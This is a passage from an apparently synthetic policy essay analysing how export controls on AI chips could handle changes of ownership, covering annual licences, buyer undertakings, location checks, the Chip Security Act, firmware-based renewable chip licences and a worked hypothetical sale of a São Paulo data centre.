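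Annual licences replaced the open-ended status. Business Recorder's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reports that Samsung and SK hynix each received one for 2026. Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) reports that the licences limit quantities and do not cover equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity. In November SK hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027.

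An annual renewal gives officials a regular chance to ask who owns the plant. If they ask and check the answer, a hidden sale can go undetected for at most a year, and for six months on average if sales happen at random times. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to add about 1,000 applications a year, roughly 3 percent of the 30,500 it processed in 2025, which took an average of 62 days each.

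Uncertainty can disrupt the companies' investment plans as well as add to their paperwork. SK Hynix's American unit, Solidigm, wanted to expand production at Dalian to help pay for two chip plants in New York that would cost about $45 billion. The Commerce Department held up approval for the equipment, and in early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026). The company said it had made no final plans. The talks also show how a renewal can become a negotiation over other interests, since officials had to weigh a restriction on China against chip production in the United States.

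Licence expiry works on chip plants because they keep needing new tools and parts. It would have less effect on a data centre that already had all the chips it wanted. BIS could instead approve the *use* of chips for a year at a time, but someone would have to act if a company kept using them after the approval ran out.

### A signature from the buyer

A licence could also require the seller to have any buyer sign the original undertaking. This would address the gap that let DarkMatter work outside CyberPoint's agreement. The State Department already imposes this requirement on some arms exporters through settlements.

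In an asset sale, the signature binds a holder that would otherwise have promised nothing. In a share sale, Cedar is already bound, but its new parent, Dogwood, is not. If Dogwood signs too, the supplier can sue a company with more money, and Dogwood can't claim it never knew about the promise. Investment funds may resist signing because they usually try to keep each company's liabilities separate.

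The term is easy to include, but a seller can ignore it, and Alder would then have a claim only against the seller. Where company law allows, Cedar's own rules could partly solve this by barring its directors from registering a new shareholder who hasn't signed. Those rules would not stop a sale further up the chain of ownership, because Cedar's list of shareholders would stay the same.

### A guarantee from the partner government

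In 2024 BIS extended validated end-user status to data centres. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the host country must assure the US government that the technology will be safe and secure. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a June 2026 copy of the regulations, still includes the scheme. BIS has also helped negotiate trade agreements that require several countries to align their export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement.

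A partner government can inspect a building, or block a sale under its own investment law, where BIS has no such power. A general promise of safety doesn't oblige it to do either. A more useful guarantee would require it to report any planned change of control and to keep the buyer away from the chips until both governments agreed. The partner would need a law allowing this, which the Netherlands lacked when Chinese investors bought Nexperia.

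The guarantee fails if the government itself wants the change, as the UAE did with CyberPoint.

### Suspending service or buying the chips back

A supplier's right to suspend service is strongest with hosted access. It is weaker with chips, which can run for a while without repairs or updates. Suspending that support may also hurt hospitals or banks that rent computing power from the data centre and had no part in the sale.

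Under a buy-back term, the supplier could require the new owner to sell the chips back at an agreed price, which could be high. Ten thousand chips that cost $30,000 each would be worth $180 million after two years if their value fell evenly to zero over five years. A supplier might not want to spend that much on old equipment, and if the owner refused to return the chips, the supplier might have to sue in a local court.

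Insolvency can undo a licensor's rights. Many countries, including the United States, limit clauses that end a contract just because one party has gone bankrupt. A term that applies to any change of ownership, whether or not a party is bankrupt, has a better chance of surviving, though a court could still delay its enforcement.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted server in a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look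 nearer without extracting its secret key or relocating the server.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports such checks, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster the company could meet the requirements. That account comes from Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

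Lawmakers introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and its sponsor later offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported data-centre chips. The department could choose location checks, but could also accept periodic inspections or written confirmation from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more staff at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031.

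Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the defence package. Congress had not yet passed it, and the final text could differ.

Huizenga's version would also let the department verify the "ownership and location" of exported chips and record their current end user. This could help after an asset sale. After a share sale, the same company would still own the chips, so the record would not show the new parent unless the department also asked who owned the company. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, fairly objects that the inspection option calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits, so a company could prepare for them.

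### Chips that need a new licence

A renewable chip licence would go further, because a chip would stop working unless a regulator kept approving it. Two earlier groups of researchers had proposed the idea. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that manufacturers could add by updating firmware, the basic software built into a chip. It would work like this:

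1. When the chip starts, or its current allowance runs out, it looks for a new licence file.
2. It checks that the file names this particular chip, carries the regulator's digital signature and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. If the file passes, the chip records the number so that nobody can use the licence again.
4. The chip counts its clock cycles, the basic steps of its work, and stops when it has used up the allowance.

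Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds

or a little under seven days. But a chip may have secure space to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. If it could record 50 over a five-year life, each would have to last about 37 days, and a new owner could use the chip for that long after the regulator stopped renewing.

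Owners could also save up licences, steal the regulator's signing key or tamper with the hardware. One faulty firmware release could let them avoid the limit indefinitely on any chip that still accepted that firmware. Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021, when it accidentally released software that removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from one of its graphics cards.

Petrie estimated that existing chips could support the system within a year, and that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. No government is known to have required such a system. Later papers apply the idea to exports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests it for countries where theft or re-export is a serious risk, with unlicensed chips running slowly instead of stopping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes blocking chips linked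 to a "disallowed actor", which could include an unapproved buyer. The chip can't detect a change of owner, so the regulator would have to find out who owns it before renewing the licence.

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Huizenga's version does not direct the department to require this.

### Selling 60 percent of a data-centre company

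Rowan, a Brazilian telecoms group, owns all of Spruce, which runs a data centre in São Paulo with 10,000 American AI chips. Rowan wants to sell 60 percent of Spruce to Willow, a Canadian investment group. A fund in Shanghai owns 30 percent of Willow.

Under the November 2026 rule on AI chips, this sale probably needs no American licence, because Spruce's ultimate parent would be Willow, which has its headquarters in Canada. BIS advises applying for a new licence after a change of owner, but that advice would matter little if Spruce had no chips on order.

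Now suppose all the terms above applied. Spruce's yearly approval comes up for renewal 120 days after the sale. Its chip licences last seven days, and it may store one spare for each chip.

| Day | If Rowan reports the sale | If Rowan hides it |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | Rowan asks BIS for consent and names Willow's main shareholders | Nobody tells BIS |
| −60 | Brazil reviews the sale under its guarantee | Brazil acts only if its own officials notice |
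| −20 | BIS consents, provided the Shanghai fund gets no seat on Spruce's board and no access to the servers | No review takes place |
| −1 | Willow signs the original undertaking | Willow signs nothing |
| 0 | Willow takes control | Willow takes control, in breach of the consent term |
| 1 | The chips pass a location check | The chips pass a location check |
| 7 | Spruce renews its chip licences under the approved owner | Spruce renews them by naming Rowan as its owner |
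| 120 | BIS checks the limits on the fund and renews the approval | BIS finds Willow in the company's records and refuses renewal; the supplier suspends service |
| 134 | The chips keep running | The last chips stop |
| 180 | Nothing further | The supplier may demand the chips at the agreed price |

The consent requirement provides most of the protection when the sale is honest. If the sale is hidden, Willow can use the chips for up to 134 days. Had Spruce renewed its yearly approval just before the sale, Willow could have had them for about 54 weeks. Weekly chip licences would shorten that only if BIS checked ownership every week, which would be expensive. The yearly check also has to use evidence that Spruce doesn't control, such as tax records or a report from the Brazilian government, because a company that lied on day 7 may lie again on day 120.

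If BIS refused consent and Rowan sold anyway, the chip licences would be much more useful, because BIS would already know about Willow. It could stop renewing the licences on day 0, so the last chips would stop by day 14.

### Would partner countries accept these terms?

Brazil could reasonably object to officials in Washington deciding who may buy a Brazilian company. Chip licences would go further by letting those officials shut down computers that Brazilian hospitals and banks rely on, perhaps during a trade dispute unrelated to the sale. Even location checks can cause suspicion. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chips, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that required location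 features could give attackers a way into systems that allied countries depend on.

A partner that dislikes the terms may buy elsewhere. Mondaq reports that opponents of a different bill, which would give American buyers priority for chips, feared that strict controls would alienate partners and drive them to rivals. South Korea's move away from Westinghouse's parts suggests the fear is realistic over the long run.

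Supporters reply that checks could lead to more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that, without checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. The argument is persuasive if BIS approves more chips for countries that accept checks, but Huizenga's version only asks the department to recommend where it could be more flexible.

The reply on shutdowns is weaker. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's version says only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, so it doesn't ban them.

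Sharing control would be a better answer. Mainly to guard against a stolen key, Petrie suggests that a chip might accept a licence only if, say, two of three regulators had signed it. If the United States, Brazil and a third country each held a key, Washington alone could not shut down Spruce's chips. But it couldn't stop the chips if Brazil and the third country supported Willow.

Brazil might find the other terms easier to accept, especially if it took part in the review. Many governments already screen foreign buyers of sensitive companies, and a yearly renewal with published grounds for refusal is less threatening than a weekly one that can stop every machine. The supplier would have less power over a dishonest owner, but a partner that had agreed to the terms would have more reason to help identify such an owner.
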